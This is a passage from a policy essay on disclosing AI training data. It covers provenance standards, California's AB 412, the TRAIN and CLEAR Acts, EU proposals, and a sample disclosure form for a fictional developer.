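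Proportions can mislead too. Chats might make up less than 1 percent of a developer's training text, but they may strongly affect how the chatbot behaves if the developer uses them all for the final tuning. A form that gives the share of each kind of data should also give the stage of training in which it was used.

A fixed form doesn't help if nobody recorded where a dataset came from. The Data & Trust Alliance, a nonprofit group of large US companies and institutions, wants that information to accompany the data. Experts from 19 of its members drew up eight standards, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the fields as source, lineage (what has happened to the data since), legal rights, privacy, recency, type, intended use and restrictions.

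The standards body OASIS (2025) then announced a committee, with companies such as Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, to turn the fields into a formal standard. OASIS sought comments on a draft until 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). IBM describes testing the fields in its approval process for data, and Hugging Face has already built them into its model cards, the pages that document models on its site.

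If the people who handled Ana's forum comment had filled in these fields, Heron AI could have read the university group's filtering rules under "lineage". But the fields suit a company's own databases better than a crawl in which every page may have a different owner. OASIS hopes to label those databases down to single columns. The fields also depend on people filling them in accurately. Whoever put a permissive license on the pirated Books3 collection could have entered the same false claim under "legal rights".

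Voluntary documentation has also spread unevenly. A 2024 study cited by Blankvoort and colleagues found that only 44.2 percent of models on Hugging Face had a model card, and those cards mostly departed from published guidelines. Researchers designed datasheets, data statements and data nutrition labels mainly for people who build or choose datasets. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* compares these formats with the EU summary, which has to serve people with legal interests in the data.

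### Asking about one work

A novelist would rather ask a developer whether it trained on her books than search a list for them. The California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as AB 412, would have required developers to put a request page on their websites. A copyright owner would prove her identity and give her works' US Copyright Office registration numbers. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data and tell her which of her works it had found. The search would have to recognize excerpts and changed file formats, for example by using fingerprints, which are short codes calculated so that similar files get similar codes.

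This would fix the main weakness of domain lists, which omit small sites and never name individual works. But Ana could not have used it, because she never registered her comment. A fingerprint search would probably miss a passage an AI model had reworded. The bill also covered only records the developer still had. It required developers to keep owners' requests for years, but not the training data, so a developer that had deleted its files could truthfully report no match.

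The digital rights group EFF (2026) called AB 412 impossible to comply with. The Copyright Office has no list that a computer can check, it registers some photographs and articles in groups with little detail about each, and a forum post doesn't show whether its author registered it. These are strong objections to making developers list every copyrighted work in advance, but weaker ones to the bill's final text, in which the owner names the work.

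The bill did not require an owner to send a copy that the developer could train on, and a registration number alone doesn't show what a work contains. Owners could solve this problem by calculating the fingerprint themselves and sending only that. A state Senate committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, ending its progress.

Two federal bills take other routes. One, the TRAIN Act, would let a copyright owner who swears to a good-faith belief that a developer used her work get a subpoena for records about her own works only. If the developer refused, a court would presume copying unless the developer proved otherwise, according to Senator Welch's summary of the bill, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks TRAIN Act of 2025* (2025). That would make refusal riskier than it is now. But the owner needs some ground for her belief, and the published training-data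 summaries give her very little.

The CLEAR Act (U.S. Congress, *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act*, 2026) would make developers describe each registered work in their training data in a notice to the Copyright Office 30 days before they release a model or use it commercially. The Office would publish the notices in a database. Developers would have to find the registered works themselves, which is the problem EFF describes. The bill caps civil penalties at $2.5 million a year, a small sum for the largest companies, but a court could also order a developer to stop using a work until it files the notice.

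The European Parliament has asked for the most disclosure. In March 2026 it adopted a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution is not binding (Eunews, 2026). SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* reports that members want an itemized list of every copyrighted work used in training, and that the lack of one could count as infringement. SCL, a group for technology lawyers, doubts that such a list is realistic. Copyright in Europe needs no registration, so the list would include nearly every recent web page used in training.

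The Parliament's idea of a register of opt-outs is more practical. The Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, proposes that the EU's intellectual property office run the register. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also calls for an EU registry, because there is no agreed standard for opting out. If the Commission dropped its rule against checking for specific content, inspectors could also use the register to look for opted-out sites in the training files.

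A new US federal law is unlikely soon. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that the White House wants the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted works is legal, and the current bills will lapse when a new Congress begins in January. A disclosure law would not have to settle that question, but it would give one side evidence. In Britain, where Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* calls for a legal duty to disclose, the government has committed only to looking at best practice.

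With a perfect search tool, Ana could learn that Heron AI had used her 120 words, but she would still have no remedy, because no company will negotiate a license for them. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licensing can't reach most training material and proposes collective payment. Such a scheme would need good totals for each type of source more than it would need Ana's name.

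### One page, a longer record and a confidential file

A one-page form can't hold a list of domains, and a member of the public doesn't want one. Developers could divide the information into three documents:

- A one-page notice for the public, with fixed questions.
- A longer public record for rightsholders and researchers, with dataset names and versions, domains, crawl dates, filtering rules and a search tool.
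- A confidential file for the regulator, with the exact share of each dataset, the names of licensors, and fingerprints of the training files.

Dividing the disclosure among documents lets each group of readers find what it needs, and lets a regulator see information that must be kept from rivals. But the documents can contradict each other, as many banks' other policies seem to contradict their two-page forms. Companies can also move anything embarrassing to the document that fewest people open. Blankvoort and colleagues therefore advise developers not to send readers elsewhere for information that belongs in the summary.

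The three documents would be less likely to contradict each other if they all came from the same records. A developer would upload a table listing the number of tokens in each dataset, and the register's software would calculate the proportions and fill them in on the public page. This would not help if California and the EU defined the same word differently. Differing definitions led banks to publish several truthful notices that don't agree.

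The following public page is for Heron 2, a model from the fictional company Heron AI. The percentages are shares of all the text the developer used, about 8 trillion tokens.

**What did Heron AI train Heron 2 on?** (Revised November 2026)

| Question | Heron AI's answer | Can you keep yours out of our next model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did we build this model on another one? | Yes, on our own Heron 1. The answers below cover both. | Does not apply |
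| 2. Did we use datasets that anyone can download? | Yes, over 50%. Mostly Common Crawl: 12 snapshots, July 2025 to June 2026. | Yes. Give us your web address. |
| 3. Did we copy websites ourselves? | Yes, 10 to 50%. Three million sites, January to August 2026. | Yes. Block our crawler, HeronBot. |
| 4. Did we pay for material? | Yes, 1 to 10%. News and textbooks. | Ask your publisher. |
| 5. Did we use people's chats with our models? | Yes, under 1%, for final tuning. No business accounts. | Yes. Switch this off in your settings. |
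| 6. Did we use data from our other products? | No | We don't use it |
| 7. Did we use text that AI wrote? | Yes, 10 to 50%. From Heron 1 and one other company's model. | No |
| 8. Did we use anything else? | Yes, under 1%. Printed books that we bought and scanned. | No |
| 9. Is your website or work in our data? | Search on our website or write to us. We answer within 30 days. | See lines 2 to 8 |

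The developer would have to answer "Yes" or "No", never "may". For each share, it would choose one of five bands: none, under 1 percent, 1 to 10, 10 to 50, and over 50. Shares would stay useful longer than the template's bands for total size, since no source can exceed 100 percent. The right-hand column comes from the bank form, but it offers a choice only about future models.

| Line | Who could use it, and for what | Who could check it |
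|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier model | A business that wants to know what its product rests on | Anyone can see whether Heron 1 has a notice, but only an inspector could find an undeclared model |
| 2. Public datasets | Ana's forum, to search the 12 snapshots for its pages | Anyone can search the snapshots, but only an inspector can see which pages Heron AI kept |
| 3. Crawled sites | A newspaper, to decide whether to block HeronBot or offer a license | The newspaper can find visits in its server log, and an inspector can look for its pages in the files |
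| 4. Paid material | An author, as a reason to question her publisher | Each licensor knows its own contract, and an inspector could read them all |
| 5 and 6. Users' data | Someone choosing between two chatbots | An inspector, or an employee who reports a false answer |
| 7. AI-written text | The other company, to enforce its terms, and researchers who study how models inherit errors | The other company may have records of Heron AI's requests |
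| 8. Anything else | Authors and publishers, to ask how the developer got its copies | An inspector could ask for the receipts |
| 9. Search | A novelist, to learn whether her book is in the data | An inspector could run sample searches and compare the answers with the files |

Every row but one includes an inspector, and no inspector does this work today. A better page would make true answers easier to use but would do much less about false ones.

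Nobody has tested this page on readers either. Blankvoort and colleagues propose testing the template's fields with the people who are meant to use them, for example in a workshop. That would catch confusing words such as "snapshot". But the survey of bank notices found that readers judge clarity badly, so a test should also ask people to find specific information. A site owner might be asked how to block the crawler, and a business buyer might be asked which of two models used more licensed material.

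The right-hand column would need the closest attention, because readers might take Heron AI's three ways to refuse as a sign that it uses less data.

### The cost to small developers

EFF warns that large companies will hire lawyers to meet a demanding rule while independent programmers and nonprofits give up. AB 412 exempted universities' noncommercial research and models trained entirely on free public datasets, but it could still have covered a volunteer who adapted someone else's model. EFF's objection is fair for the search tool, which costs far more to build than a page costs to fill in.

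Developers could share much of that work. If 50 small developers train on the same snapshots of Common Crawl, one search service could cover all of them, and each would only have to name the snapshots and its filtering rules. Someone who modifies another company's model could fill in line 1 and describe only the data they added, as the EU rules already allow. The small organizations that wrote the best-graded EU summaries show that small developers can complete the page itself, at least if they use mostly public data.

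### Trade secrets and lawsuits

The blueprint's table of each dataset's exact share would come close to revealing a developer's recipe, so it belongs in the confidential file. A rival would learn little from the broad bands on the public page. The search tool is a less obvious risk, because a competitor could reconstruct the whole list of sources by submitting a million web addresses. AB 412 would have made this difficult by requiring proof of identity and allowing each copyright owner one request per model every three months, unless the owner had new information.

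Developers also fear that disclosure invites lawsuits, which is a real risk after a $1.5 billion settlement. Opponents of AB 412 called it a system of compulsory discovery before a case has begun, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026). They also objected to its penalties of $1,000 for each day of delay. A developer that left 10,000 owners waiting for ten days could in theory owe $100 million. The final text mostly resolved the objection to penalties by requiring owners to give notice before suing and letting developers avoid the penalty by replying within 30 days.

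The complaint about discovery is harder to answer. EFF counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, and argues that uncertainty about training data hasn't kept copyright owners out of court. That is true of publishers and groups of well-known authors. The committee points out that owners can now learn whether a developer used a particular work only by suing, and that many artists can't afford to.

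Secrecy therefore protects developers mainly from people with little money. The Concept Art Association, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that disclosure would also prevent some lawsuits, because a developer could assure an artist that her work wasn't in the data. But developers that copied from pirate libraries have good reason to fear being asked what they used, and no form can remove that fear without defeating its own purpose. The TRAIN Act instead penalizes developers that refuse to answer.

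### A safe harbor for developers

California could offer AI developers the same kind of safe harbor that banks have by publishing a form and treating anyone who completes it correctly as complying with AB 2013. Developers would know how much to write, and readers would get answers they could compare.

Developers might fill in the boxes and do no more. Orr compares the current California disclosures to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater". OpenAI's, for instance, lists types of sources without making clear to copyright holders whether their property is included. A safe harbor that accepted such answers would give them official approval. The bank version served the public better because examiners could check the answers. California has no examiners for AI, so a developer there would be protected without having its answers inspected.

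The EU doesn't need this incentive because its template is compulsory. But it may have created something like a safe harbor in practice, if a vague summary and a polite reply are enough to avoid a letter from the AI Office.

A Californian safe harbor would be worth having if it covered only the layout and wording, excluded any answer containing "may", and gave no protection against copyright or privacy claims. It should also expire every three years unless the state reissues the form, so that someone has to review the questions. The bank form's protection has no end date, so no regulator had to decide whether its questions still made sense after banks moved online.
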